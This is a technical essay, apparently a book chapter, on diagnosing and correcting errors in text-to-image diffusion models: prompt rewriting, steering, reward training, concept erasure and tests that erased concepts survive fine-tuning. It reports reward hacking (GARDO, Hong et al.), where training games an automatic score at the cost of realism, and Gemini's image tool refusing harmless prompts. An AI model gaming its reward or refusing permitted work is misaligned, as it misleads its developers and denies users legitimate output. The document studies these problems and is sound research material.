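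Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, to forget the styles of 30 artists. They trained either the whole model or only the five of its 28 blocks that their method ranked highest for each style. Training five blocks removed the styles about as well as training the whole model, did less harm to other styles and to general quality, and used about 30% less memory. This shows that training fewer blocks can do less harm, but without a comparison to five blocks chosen at random, it doesn't show that the method chose the right five.

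FairFlow's developers did make such a comparison, although for steering. The table gives averages over their three tests on Stable Diffusion 3, with picture quality as scored by an automatic judge:

| Layers steered | Fairness | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.148 | 0.749 |
| Random layers | 0.445 | 0.745 |
| Located layers | 0.582 | 0.715 |
| Located layers, weaker steering | 0.426 | 0.719 |

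Chen, Zhang and colleagues take this to confirm that control over stereotypes is concentrated in the located layers. But steering random layers achieved about two thirds of the improvement and hardly affected picture quality. With weaker steering, the located layers did slightly worse than the random ones on both measures. Stronger steering at random layers might have closed the remaining gap, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the location or the strength made the difference.

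How the researchers obtained the vectors mattered more than where they added them. When they replaced the trained vectors with the difference between the activations for two prompts, fairness was no better than in the original model.

Before relying on a location, an engineer can test it more fairly by making the same edit in the located layers and in several random sets of layers of the same size. They can then adjust the strength of each edit until all of them degrade unrelated pictures equally. If editing the located layers still corrects more of the bad pictures, the search was useful.

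## Correcting a mistake without knowing its cause

Engineers have made some of the biggest measured improvements to image models without looking inside them. They need to be able to recognise bad pictures and make them rarer, but they don't need to know which layer or feature was responsible. These improvements are the best argument that repair doesn't depend on interpretability. The methods range from generating the picture again, which takes seconds, to retraining the model on new captions.

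### Drawing again and rewriting the prompt

The easiest correction is to generate the picture again with another seed and keep the better result. If the model omits a requested scarf from 30% of pictures, two attempts will both fail 9% of the time, and three will all fail 2.7% of the time. But if it omits the scarf from 95% of pictures, three attempts will all fail 86% of the time.

In such cases, rewording the prompt may help. *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a system called TARA. It splits the prompt into claims, such as "the scarf is red", and a vision-language model checks each one against a first picture. Each type of failure has its own remedy. For a wrong count, the new prompt gives the number in words and digits and asks for separate objects. For garbled lettering, it quotes the exact text. A language model combines the remedies into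 one prompt, the generator draws a second picture, and TARA keeps that picture only if it satisfies more of the claims than the first.

The table shows the percentage of claims that the pictures satisfied on a benchmark called DSG. It includes BeautifulPrompt, an older rewriter designed to make pictures more attractive:

| Model | Original prompt | TARA | BeautifulPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 61.7 | 69.9 | 38.2 |
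| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 40.1 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 74.5 | 81.8 | 44.9 |
| Janus-Pro (autoregressive) | 71.7 | 80.6 | 45.6 |

TARA's gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the same judge decides which picture to keep and then scores it. When four other judges scored the pictures, TARA's lead over the best earlier rewriter shrank from 4.1 points to between 2.4 and 3.2. Some of the improvement also comes from having a second attempt and being able to reject it, since the score fell by 3.6 points without the option to go back to the first picture. In a sample of 100 cases, though, people found TARA's picture more faithful to the prompt in 62% of comparisons for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the original more faithful in 18%.

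Liu, Ma and colleagues call the checking stage "diagnosis", but it only identifies what is wrong with the picture. TARA can report that there are four bunnies instead of three without any information about how the model drew the fourth. This makes the method easy to reuse. *POET* (2025) trains a rewriter by rewarding it for prompts that lead to better pictures, and the trained rewriter also works with other image models, whose internals may be quite different.

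### Gemini's overcorrection

In February 2024, Google had to withdraw image generation from its Gemini app, three weeks after launching it, because a correction had gone too far. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gives the company's account. Google had tuned the feature, which used a model called Imagen 2, to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't always produce people of one ethnicity.

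The tuning didn't allow for prompts where showing a range of people was clearly wrong. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) lists racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers and non-white Founding Fathers among the results. Raghavan adds that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and promised extensive testing before it restored the feature.

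Raghavan doesn't say whether the "tuning" rewrote prompts, changed the model's weights, or both, so the episode is weak evidence about prompt rewriting in particular. But it does show the risk of applying one correction to every prompt when only some need it.

Interpretability probably would not have prevented the mistake. Even if Google's engineers had known exactly which layers produced stereotyped football players, they would still have had to decide which prompts should show a range of people. A test set that included historical prompts would probably have exposed the problem.

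### Intervening while the picture forms

A program can also watch for errors during generation. One of the best-known methods, Attend-and-Excite, published by Chefer and coauthors in 2023, deals with missing objects. At each denoising step, it looks at the cross-attention weights $a_{is}$ between grid positions $i$ and an object word $s$, and calculates

$$L_s=-\max_i a_{is}$$

The method then changes the unfinished picture slightly to lower this loss, so that at least one position attends more strongly to the word. If the highest attention weight is 0.8 for "bunny" and 0.1 for "scarf", the method strengthens attention to "scarf".

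Attend-and-Excite doesn't require finding the responsible layer, but it assumes that weak attention is the problem. It also calculates gradients through the denoiser at every corrected step, which is slow.

Guo, Agarwal and colleagues avoid these gradients in *Improving Faithfulness of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models through Inference Intervention*. Their method, developed partly at Amazon, uses GLIGEN, a diffusion model that accepts a layout along with the prompt. A language model writes the layout from the prompt, listing the objects and giving each one a box.

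At step 45 of 50, an object detector compares the unfinished picture with the layout. If it finds errors, the program returns to the first step and generates the picture again with a modified prediction:

$$\hat\epsilon=\sum_i w_i\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t\mid i)$$

The sum includes the original prompt and layout, a layout of the missing objects, a layout of the wrong objects, and an empty prompt. The missing objects get a positive weight and the wrong ones a negative weight, so the formula works like guidance with extra terms. The program also supplies a reference picture of each missing object. It applies the correction up to step 25, because continuing brought no significant improvement.

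On a benchmark called VPEval, the percentage of correct pictures rose in every category:

| | Object present | Count | Position | Relative size | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIGEN | 97.5 | 74.7 | 53.3 | 28.9 | 63.6 |
| With correction | 98.3 | 80.0 | 62.3 | 40.5 | 70.3 |

The average time per picture rose from 7.15 to 16.63 seconds, long enough for GLIGEN to draw two complete pictures and for the detector to select the better one. Guo and colleagues compare their method with other correction methods but not with this simpler alternative, so it isn't clear how much the targeted feedback adds.

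Checking earlier would save time, but at steps 15 and 25 the picture was probably still too noisy for the detector. The method also depends on the layout, which is wrong in roughly a tenth of cases. A mistake in the layout can make the program change a picture that was already right.

### Reaching concepts that prompts miss

Sometimes a model can draw what the user wants, but no prompt reliably gets it to do so. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) studied this problem by training small models on pictures of two coloured shapes, one partly covering the other. The captions had the form "a red triangle behind a green square". The researchers started with 1,000 pictures of each of 54 combinations, then made the data worse in controlled ways.

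They compared prompts with steering vectors learned from examples. To find a vector $v$, they took pictures of the desired combination, froze the model's weights and minimised the usual noise-prediction error:

$$L=\mathbb E\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c+v)\big\|^2$$

Here $c$ is the output of the text encoder. Another version adds the vector at the U-Net's bottleneck. Unlike steering with a sparse autoencoder's feature, this method doesn't require anyone to find or name a feature first.

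With balanced data, prompts and steered text vectors both produced the right combination more than 90% of the time. Accuracy fell gradually as a concept became rarer in the training pictures, then dropped sharply once the concept appeared in less than about 1% of them, though less so for steering. When the researchers removed every training picture with a square in front, prompts could no longer produce one, but steering still succeeded more than half the time. The model could evidently draw squares in front even though its training pictures showed them only at the back.

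Steering also helped when two concepts always appeared together. In one data set, the shape at the back was blue if and only if it was a circle. Prompts couldn't separate the colour from the shape, but steering did so with moderate success. The researchers also improved a few pictures from Stable Diffusion, including one of a person who was supposed to be walking left.

A successful steering vector, like a successful rewording of the prompt, shows that the denoiser can draw the combination, but not why the original prompt failed. The method also needs pictures of the target, which may be hard to find for things that were rare in the model's training data.

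### Better captions

Steering helped much less when the training captions left out details. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues removed some of the four properties (the colour and shape of each object) from the captions. When the captions specified fewer than two properties, average accuracy fell below 30% even with steering. The models usually drew the specified properties correctly but did little better than chance on the others.

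This supports *recaptioning*, which means training on fuller, machine-written captions, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 3. The developer doesn't have to find where the old model confused colours, because more informative captions should help with many mistakes at once. However, Guo and colleagues note that DALL·E 3 still had trouble with words such as "left" and "right".

Recaptioning is expensive because the model has to be retrained on a large part of the data. The 1% threshold is a poor guide to how many pictures to add. It meant about 540 pictures in the experiment, but it would mean ten million in a data set of a billion. A large model probably needs a minimum number of examples more than a fixed share of the data.

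### Fine-tuning on corrected examples

Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of pictures. To correct the bunny's fur, an engineer could collect pictures of white bunnies in red scarves, pair them with accurate captions and train with the ordinary noise-prediction loss. If such pictures are scarce, the engineer can use the model to generate many pictures, perhaps with rewritten prompts, and keep the correct ones.

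The model may also learn whatever else those pictures have in common. If most of the good bunnies are in evening light, the model may put later bunnies in evening light too. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on self-improving models, tests for this by having a vision-language model answer four yes/no questions about each picture to detect visual styles not specified in the prompt.

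### Training with rewards

Reinforcement learning can train a model without correct pictures to copy. The model draws several pictures for a prompt, an automatic judge gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used version for flow-matching models.

For a prompt that asks for a certain number of objects, they use the reward

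$$r=1-\frac{|N_{\text{drawn}}-N_{\text{requested}}|}{N_{\text{requested}}}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for three bunnies, and four pictures show 3, 4, 3 and 2. Their rewards are 1, 0.67, 1 and 0.67. The method subtracts the average of the group and divides by its standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The results are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Training then adjusts the weights so that the steps that produced the first and third pictures become more likely and the others less likely. Each picture's result applies equally to all its steps. The method doesn't identify when the extra bunny appeared, but over many pictures the changes that matter should add up while the others average out.

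Flow-matching models normally use no randomness after the starting noise, so for a given prompt, each starting noise leads to only one picture. To get alternatives, Liu, Liu and colleagues add noise at each step in a way that keeps the overall distribution of pictures the same.

They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts like those in GenEval, a benchmark that tests counts, colours and positions. The model's accuracy rose from 63% to 95%. Separate training for lettering raised its accuracy from 59% to 92%. They report that the method clearly outperformed fine-tuning on selected pictures. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a later variant that reached 97% on GenEval in fewer training steps.

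One of GenEval's six tasks is to give two objects the right colours, which is what went wrong with the red-furred bunny. Stable Diffusion 1.5 got 6% of these pictures right and DALL·E 3 got 45%. The overall score is the average of the six task scores, so a model that scored 95% overall must have scored at least 70% on this one. No method based on tracing or editing internal features has shown a comparable improvement across so many prompts.

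The result is limited because the same detection software produced both the rewards and the test scores, and the training and test prompts came from the same templates. Liu, Liu and colleagues removed duplicates from the training set, so the model didn't simply memorise the test prompts, but it may do worse on prompts written in another style.

More recent models have also improved with reward training:

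- *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) gives results for a general-purpose model from before and after this stage. Its score on a broad benchmark rose from 55.23 to 57.84, and its rating for image editing, based on users' votes between pairs of pictures, rose from 1256 to 1349. On the usual Elo scale, that difference means winning about 63% of comparisons with the earlier version.
- *PromptEcho* (2026) describes training a related model, Qwen-Image-2512, with rewards from a vision-language model and no human labels. Before training, its posters often contained Chinese characters with missing or extra strokes. Afterwards the characters were clearly more accurate.

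### When the model games its reward

A reward measures only part of what people want, and training can raise the reward while making everything else worse. This is called *reward gaming* or *reward hacking*. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured this in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by rewarding it only for accurate lettering. The text improved, but the pictures became noisy and their backgrounds blurred.

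The usual protection is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training then maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of the difference between the two models, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p_0(x)$ is the original probability of a picture $x$ and $r(x)$ its reward, the best solution is

$$p(x)=\frac1Z\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two pictures that were equally likely at first, with rewards that differ by 0.1. At $\beta=0.1$, the higher-scoring picture becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. At $\beta=0.01$, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, even if a person would prefer the other picture.

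GARDO applies the penalty to only about 10% of the pictures. It chooses those that the reward ranks much higher than two other automatic judges do, since such pictures are the most likely to be exploiting a flaw. It also updates the reference model from time to time and gives extra credit to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group. The table compares the results:

| Training for lettering | Text accuracy | GenEval | Preference score | Diversity |
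|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| 600 steps, no penalty | 0.93 | 0.52 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| 600 steps, penalty on all pictures | 0.86 | 0.64 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| 600 steps, GARDO | 0.92 | 0.65 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| 1,400 steps, GARDO | 0.96 | 0.60 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

Without a penalty, the model got much better at lettering but worse at counts, colours and positions. The ordinary penalty prevented this decline but slowed the improvement in lettering. GARDO did well on every measure at 600 steps, but by 1,400 steps its GenEval score had fallen below the starting value, so even this method only delays some of the damage.

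The run with the ordinary penalty also didn't divide rewards by their standard deviation. He and colleagues found that this division can encourage gaming. If two pictures have rewards of 0.500 and 0.501, the division turns this meaningless difference into −1 and 1, and training treats the first picture as a failure and the second as a success.

GARDO trained a model on prompts for one to nine objects. The model's accuracy rose from 1% to 38% for ten objects and from 1% to 18% for eleven, although it had not been trained on either number. By comparison, when Mazur and colleagues strengthened the internal features for "five", their model's counts became less accurate. In this case, training corrected miscounting more effectively than changing internal features did, even though the engineers did not know how the model counts.

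Preference scores are especially easy to game. *Guidance Matters* (2026) finds that for most prompts the scores rise with a picture's colour saturation, so a model can raise its score by making every picture more vivid. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in Janus-Pro, which is an autoregressive model, not a diffusion model. Training the larger version of Janus-Pro on a preference score raised its aesthetic rating from 0.553 to 0.653, but its realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475 and its consistency with the prompt from 0.434 to 0.416.

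Hong and colleagues then tested the scoring models on 202 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair had visible flaws, such as duplicated limbs. The preference score was higher for the clean picture in only 53% of pairs, barely better than chance, and a widely used aesthetic score was higher for it in 42%. Training can't remove a flaw that the scoring model doesn't detect, and may well make it more common. When they added a scoring model made specifically to detect such flaws, realism in the larger image generator rose to 0.661.

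Researchers disagree about how serious the problem still is. Liu, Liu and colleagues report very little gaming when they use a suitable penalty, while *PAST* (2026) calls the problem unresolved.

### When training makes the model harder to read

A correction can also make the next mistake harder to trace. In *Trade-Offs in Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models between Accuracy and Interpretability* (2024), Dombrowski, Reynaud and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on about 163,000 chest X-rays and their radiology reports. They trained the text encoder along with the denoiser in one version and froze it in the other.

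To measure interpretability, they checked whether the attention map for a disease's name covered the area that radiologists had marked. On their scale, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Image quality is the FID, for which lower is better:

| | FID | Location of disease | Disease recognisable to a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 237.6 | 60.6 | – |
| Text encoder trained | 61.9 | 54 | 77.3 |
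| Text encoder frozen | 75.5 | 79 | 77.1 |

Training the text encoder produced more realistic X-rays, with a better FID, but made the attention maps almost useless for finding the disease. The classifier recognised the diseases about equally well in X-rays generated with and without this training.

The model with the trained encoder remained partly interpretable, although Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that it lost its interpretability completely. Some of the information had moved to the marker at the end of the text. Attention to that marker still located diseases fairly well, almost as well as it did in the frozen version. An engineer who looked only at attention to the disease's name would have missed this information.

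The trade-off isn't universal either. Freezing the text encoder while fine-tuning on everyday photographs gave both a better FID (19.4 against 25.0) and slightly better maps (91.5 against 90.1). The trade-off may arise mainly when the new subject is far from the encoder's training data. Still, an engineer who corrects a model by fine-tuning shouldn't assume that earlier attention maps or layer locations remain valid.

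### What a successful correction leaves unknown

Reward training has a better record than any repair based on a model's internals when the mistake is common and a judge can reliably recognise it. An engineer who only needs to reduce miscounting may reasonably ignore its cause.

Knowing the cause matters more for predicting where else the model will fail. Chen and colleagues' work on the text encoder gave a reason why Stable Diffusion favours the first of two animals, and that reason suggests that other pairs of objects will have the same problem. A lower failure rate after reward training doesn't help engineers make such predictions. If 5% of pictures are still wrong, they can't tell whether the remaining errors have the original cause or a different one.

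The engineer also can't tell whether the correction removed the cause or only hid it. A prompt rewriter that always adds "white fur" may hide the model's tendency to spread colours, which could reappear when a user switches the rewriter off. In the farm pictures, rewriting hid one of the image model's own errors in this way. Reward training changes the model itself, but it too may suppress a mistake only for the kinds of prompt used in training.

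Rare mistakes are also hard to correct. If a model makes an error once in 100,000 pictures, the error will seldom appear during reward training, and redrawing helps only if somebody notices it. Understanding the mechanism behind the error could help an engineer find prompts that trigger the error more often.

### Corrections after release

A company that runs its model on its own servers can correct it for everyone at once. Google switched off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people for all users. OpenAI can tighten the filters described in its system card for Images 2.5, change the prompt rewriter or replace the weights, and users will get the change with their next picture.

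None of this works for weights that people have already downloaded. A developer can publish a corrected version, but the old file still runs on any computer that has a copy, without contacting the developer. Removing it from the official site doesn't remove it from other sites. Old models can stay in use for years. Liu, Ma and colleagues were still running experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in July 2026.

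Modified versions of a model also have to be corrected separately. OpenJourney, for example, started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a correction to the original wouldn't reach it unless its makers or users applied the correction themselves. Somebody who benefits from the mistake, such as a user who wants pictures that the developer now blocks, has no reason to apply it. Corrections outside the weights are even easier to avoid, because anyone who runs the model directly can leave out the prompt rewriter and the filters.

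## Checking that a correction worked and broke nothing else

After a correction, the mistake can return under conditions the engineer didn't test, or the correction can spoil pictures that used to be right. Researchers have studied both problems most closely in *concept erasure*, which changes a model so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style or kind of content. Tests for both problems also suit other corrections. For example, an engineer who has stopped red from spreading onto the bunny's fur should also check that the model can still draw a red fox.

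### A test plan

Suppose an engineer has erased cats from a model. A reasonable plan would include these tests:

| Test | What failure looks like | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompts with fresh seeds | "A photo of a cat" still gives a cat | Other wordings may still give one |
| Paraphrases and indirect descriptions | "Kitten", or a description of a purring pet, gives a cat | The original model may have failed on the same description |
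| Similar concepts | Tigers come out wrong or vanish | The damage may fall on concepts that nobody listed |
| Unrelated prompts | Pictures of boats no longer match the prompt | A good average can hide a few prompts that broke |
| Overall image quality | Bodies look distorted and details smeared | A good-looking picture can show the wrong thing |
| The same tests after later fine-tuning | Cats return after somebody trains the model on another subject | Longer or different training may still bring them back |

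Each test needs results from the original model for comparison. The first test also needs seeds that weren't used to choose the correction's settings, because an engineer who tried twenty settings and kept the one that worked best on a hundred seeds has partly selected for luck on those seeds.

Even if every test picture is clean, the true failure rate may be above zero. If that rate is $p$, the chance of getting $n$ clean pictures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p\approx3/n$, so it takes about 3,000 clean pictures to rule out failure rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

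### Asking for the concept without naming it

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, including everyday objects, celebrities, art styles and brand logos. They prompted the models with each concept's name and with descriptions that avoid the name. For a dog, one description began "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". They generated 30 pictures per prompt and used classifiers to check what was in them.

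The table gives their results for objects, as percentages of pictures. ESD fine-tunes the denoiser to steer away from a concept, and MACE combines a closed-form edit with fine-tuning:

| | Erased object, named | Erased object, long description | Random other objects | Similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 94.3 | 76.8 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 38.3 | 87.8 | 74.6 |
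| Unified Concept Editing | 17.4 | 26.2 | 93.4 | 86.0 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 29.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 |

MACE seems to have erased the objects almost completely when prompts named them, but the edited model still drew them from nearly three in ten descriptions. Of these three methods, Unified Concept Editing did worst on names and best on descriptions, so which method looks best can depend on the test. The two methods outside this group of three hardly erased objects at all.

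Descriptions can still produce an erased concept, probably because many edits target the link between a name and a picture. A closed-form edit changes what the model does with the vector for "dog", but a description of a dog reaches the denoiser through the vectors for words like "tail" and "playful".

The results for celebrities show why the original model's score matters. Given long descriptions, the unedited model already failed to draw the right person in 92.5% of pictures. After MACE, 97.6% didn't show the celebrity, so this test left little room to measure the edit's effect.

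### Damage to similar concepts

In Unified Concept Editing's own tests, erasing one of ten kinds of object left the other nine intact. Wei and colleagues found largely the same for random objects. But for the five objects most similar to the erased one, the share of correct pictures fell by 8.5 percentage points with Unified Concept Editing and by about 20 with ESD. An engineer who tests only random objects will miss most of this damage.

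Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, measured the trade-off between suppressing a concept and preserving its neighbours. They used more than ten prompts per concept and ten seeds per prompt, with CLIP as the judge. The table gives the share of pictures in which CLIP recognised the concept, averaged over ten erased objects. Receler and AdvUnlearn are methods that also train the model to withstand prompts designed to defeat the erasure:

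| | Erased object | Its synonyms | Similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% |

Unified Concept Editing did little harm to similar objects but left the erased object recognisable in two fifths of the pictures. The other four methods suppressed the object better, but each reduced recognition of similar objects by about 20 points. Among those four, stronger suppression caused almost no further loss. For artists' styles, the harm varied more between methods. Recognition of similar artists fell from 69.0% to 61.0% after Unified Concept Editing and to 22.8% after Receler.

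One way to reduce the damage to neighbouring concepts is to add them to the list of protected concepts. Amara and colleagues did this when erasing cats, protecting tigers, panthers and other similar animals. Images of the neighbours improved, though not to their original quality, but the more neighbours the researchers protected, the more the cats came back. They show this with example pictures and don't give a rate. We would expect this result if cats and tigers share directions, since an edit can't both remove and preserve a shared direction.

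The list itself is hard to write. In *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then asked for objects with a similar shape or context:

| After erasing "gun" | Phone | Camera | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.0% | 92.5% | 96.3% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 93.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| ESD | 79.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% |
| Co-Erasing | 53.1% | 39.7% | 55.6% |

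Co-Erasing uses both images and text to learn what to erase, so when erasing "gun" it may have learned to avoid things held in the hand or shaped like a barrel. An engineer who chose test concepts close in meaning to "gun" would probably have tested "rifle" and "knife" but not "umbrella".

For artists' styles, even a careful list may not help much. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested 24 other concepts for each erased one, eight near, eight at a middle distance and eight far away. If distance made no difference, each group would suffer a third of the damage. By one of its two measures, the near group suffered 39.4% of the damage when an object was erased and 34.5% when a style was erased, while the far group suffered 29.4% and 32.5%. The difference between objects and styles is modest, but the damage from erasing a style was spread almost evenly.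 Similarly, in EMMA's tests, the share of correct pictures for randomly chosen other styles fell from 67.5% to 31.3% after ESD erased one style.

### Why the neighbours suffer

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, blame structure that the erased concept shares with others. The value vector for Snoopy, for instance, contains whatever makes a picture a cartoon as well as whatever makes it Snoopy. A method that removes everything along this vector $t$ therefore weakens other cartoon characters too. Their method, CARE, records the vectors of $M$ concepts to keep, stacks them as the rows of a matrix $B$, and erases along a different direction:

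$$d=\Big(\tfrac1M B^\top B+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t$$

Suppose two numbers describe each concept, the first for cartoon structure and the second for what is peculiar to Snoopy. Let $t=(1,1)$, let the only concept to keep be $(1,0)$, and let $\gamma=0.5$. Then $d=(0.67,\,2)$, which points mostly towards the Snoopy part. Removing everything along $t$ would turn the kept concept into $(0.5,-0.5)$, while removing everything along $d$ turns it into $(0.9,-0.3)$. Some damage remains, but it is less than half as large. A larger $\gamma$ brings the direction of $d$ closer to that of $t$, which favours erasure over preservation.

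On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CARE weakened Snoopy slightly more than AdaVD, an earlier method that erases along $t$, and did less harm to all five other concepts tested. The FID for Mickey Mouse was 4.4 with CARE, 5.7 with AdaVD and 118 with MACE. So better preservation doesn't always require weaker erasure. But when CARE was used to erase Snoopy and Mickey together, Mickey remained more recognisable than with AdaVD. Both methods work during generation and don't change the weights, so they are as easy to omit as a filter.

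*OrthoEraser* (2026) attributes much of the damage to other concepts to superposition. This is a hypothesis, but CARE's results fit it. The damage also depends on what replaces the erased concept. Many methods redirect every erased concept to the same neutral word or to an empty prompt. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing a replacement for each erased concept preserved the others better.

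### Unrelated prompts and overall quality

Researchers usually check the rest of the model by generating pictures from thousands of ordinary captions and computing an average CLIP score and FID. These scores can miss serious damage. When used to erase guns, Co-Erasing and Li and colleagues' method in *Beyond Text Prompts* had the same CLIP score, 0.304, but the model drew a camera correctly in only 39.7% of pictures after Co-Erasing, compared with 92.1% after the other method. Few ordinary captions mention cameras or other objects like guns, so damage to them hardly affects the average.

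FID can improve even while a model gets worse at following prompts, because it doesn't measure whether each picture matches its prompt. In EMMA's object tests, FID fell from 42.9 to 34.8 after ESD (lower is better), even though ESD harmed similar objects more than the other two methods in the table above.

People notice the damage an edit does to concepts it should have preserved. Amara et al. asked 11 colleagues to compare pictures of such concepts made before and after an edit with Unified Concept Editing. The colleagues generally preferred the originals for overall quality and saw fewer distortions in them. The originals' advantage was smaller for faithfulness to the prompt, so a test that checks only whether a prompted tiger is present would have missed part of the problem.

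Quality also depends on the strength of the erasure. In *Bi-Erasing*, Chen, Wang and Li (2025) varied the strength of ESD when erasing nudity. Unwanted pictures became steadily rarer as the strength rose, but the FID worsened sharply above 1.0. An engineer should therefore test several strengths, because testing only one wouldn't show where such a threshold lies.

Erasing a concept can also change who appears in pictures of people, which is easy to forget to check. Wei and colleagues measured how much more closely pictures of "a person" resembled pictures of men than pictures of women. On their scale, this gap rose from 0.005 to between 0.007 and 0.014 after erasure with ESD, depending on the kind of concept erased. They write that ESD also increased ethnic bias, but their CLIP figures for ethnicity stayed level or fell.

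The other check is whether the correction slows down image generation. Wei and colleagues report that the time per picture rose from 2.5 to 14.7 seconds after Unified Concept Editing erased objects. That method changes the values of existing weights without adding any, so the delay probably comes from the software rather than the edit.

### Whether the erasure survives fine-tuning

People who download a model often fine-tune it on a few of their own photographs, perhaps of a pet. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tested whether erased concepts stay erased after this kind of fine-tuning. They erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned each model on four photographs of a dog. They used three common fine-tuning methods, usually for 200 steps.

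The table shows how often prompts for the erased concept succeeded, in percent. The ranges cover the three fine-tuning methods. ResAlign and SHACE are erasure methods designed to withstand fine-tuning, and SHACE is Li and colleagues' own:

| | Gun, before | Gun, after | Nudity, before | Nudity, after | Van Gogh, before | Van Gogh, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 | 6–24 | 44 | 34–57 | 2 | 6–10 |
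| Unified Concept Editing | 8 | 10–14 | 28 | 53–58 | 2 | 2–6 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 | 10–14 | 2 | 17–30 | 2 | 8–10 |
| ResAlign | 4 | 4–8 | 12 | 12–14 | 8 | 8–10 |
| SHACE | 0 | 2–6 | 2 | 2–6 | 0 | 0–6 |

Some of these changes are large. Co-Erasing had almost eliminated nudity, but after training on dog photographs, nudity returned in 17% to 30% of cases. Many of the smaller changes may be noise. The figures for guns and Van Gogh are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 pictures per test, so a rise from 8% to 10% would mean one more picture.

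Li and colleagues found that some attention heads change little during fine-tuning. In erased models, these heads' outputs also end up closer to the original model's than other heads' outputs do. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged and puts the erasure elsewhere. After one kind of fine-tuning, guns returned in 6% of cases with SHACE, compared with 34% without this protection.

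But protecting 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable ones, gave 4%. On these ordinary prompts, it seems to have mattered that some heads stayed fixed, but not which ones. On a harder set of prompts, protecting the stable heads worked better, giving 16% compared with 38% and 42% for the other two choices.

Passing this test shows only that an erasure survives training unrelated to the erased concept. Li and colleagues state that neither their method nor existing methods that change the weights can guarantee anything if someone deliberately retrains the model on the concept. They also experimented only on U-Nets, so their results don't show how well erasures would hold up in diffusion transformers.

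Four photographs of a dog can't teach a model what a gun looks like. If the model can draw guns again after training on those photographs, the erasure must have left most of that ability in the weights.

### Avoiding a concept and losing the ability to draw it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways an erasure might work. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the edited model can still draw the erased concept, such as a cat, but prompting for one no longer makes it do so. In *destruction-based removal*, the model becomes unlikely to produce a cat under any conditions.

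One study compared seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles. With ordinary prompts, a classifier recognised the erased concept in at most 4.4% of pictures for every method, so this test barely distinguished them. In a broader set of tests, Unified Concept Editing and ESD mostly seemed to make the model avoid the concept, while *gradient ascent*, which trains the model to make the concept less likely, came closer to removing it. Some methods looked like removal in one test and avoidance in another, so the two are better seen as ends of a range.

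The images a model produces in place of an erased concept are a clue to whether the concept was removed or is only being avoided. After removal, a prompt for the concept tends to produce the same related concept repeatedly, while after avoidance the results vary more. Lu and colleagues warn that this clue can mislead, because avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes.

Methods that removed a concept more thoroughly also did more harm to unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 75.0% of pictures after Unified Concept Editing, about 71% after ESD and 52.2% after gradient ascent. A company that keeps its model on its own servers might reasonably accept avoidance to keep the better pictures, but avoidance is riskier when anyone can download and change the weights.

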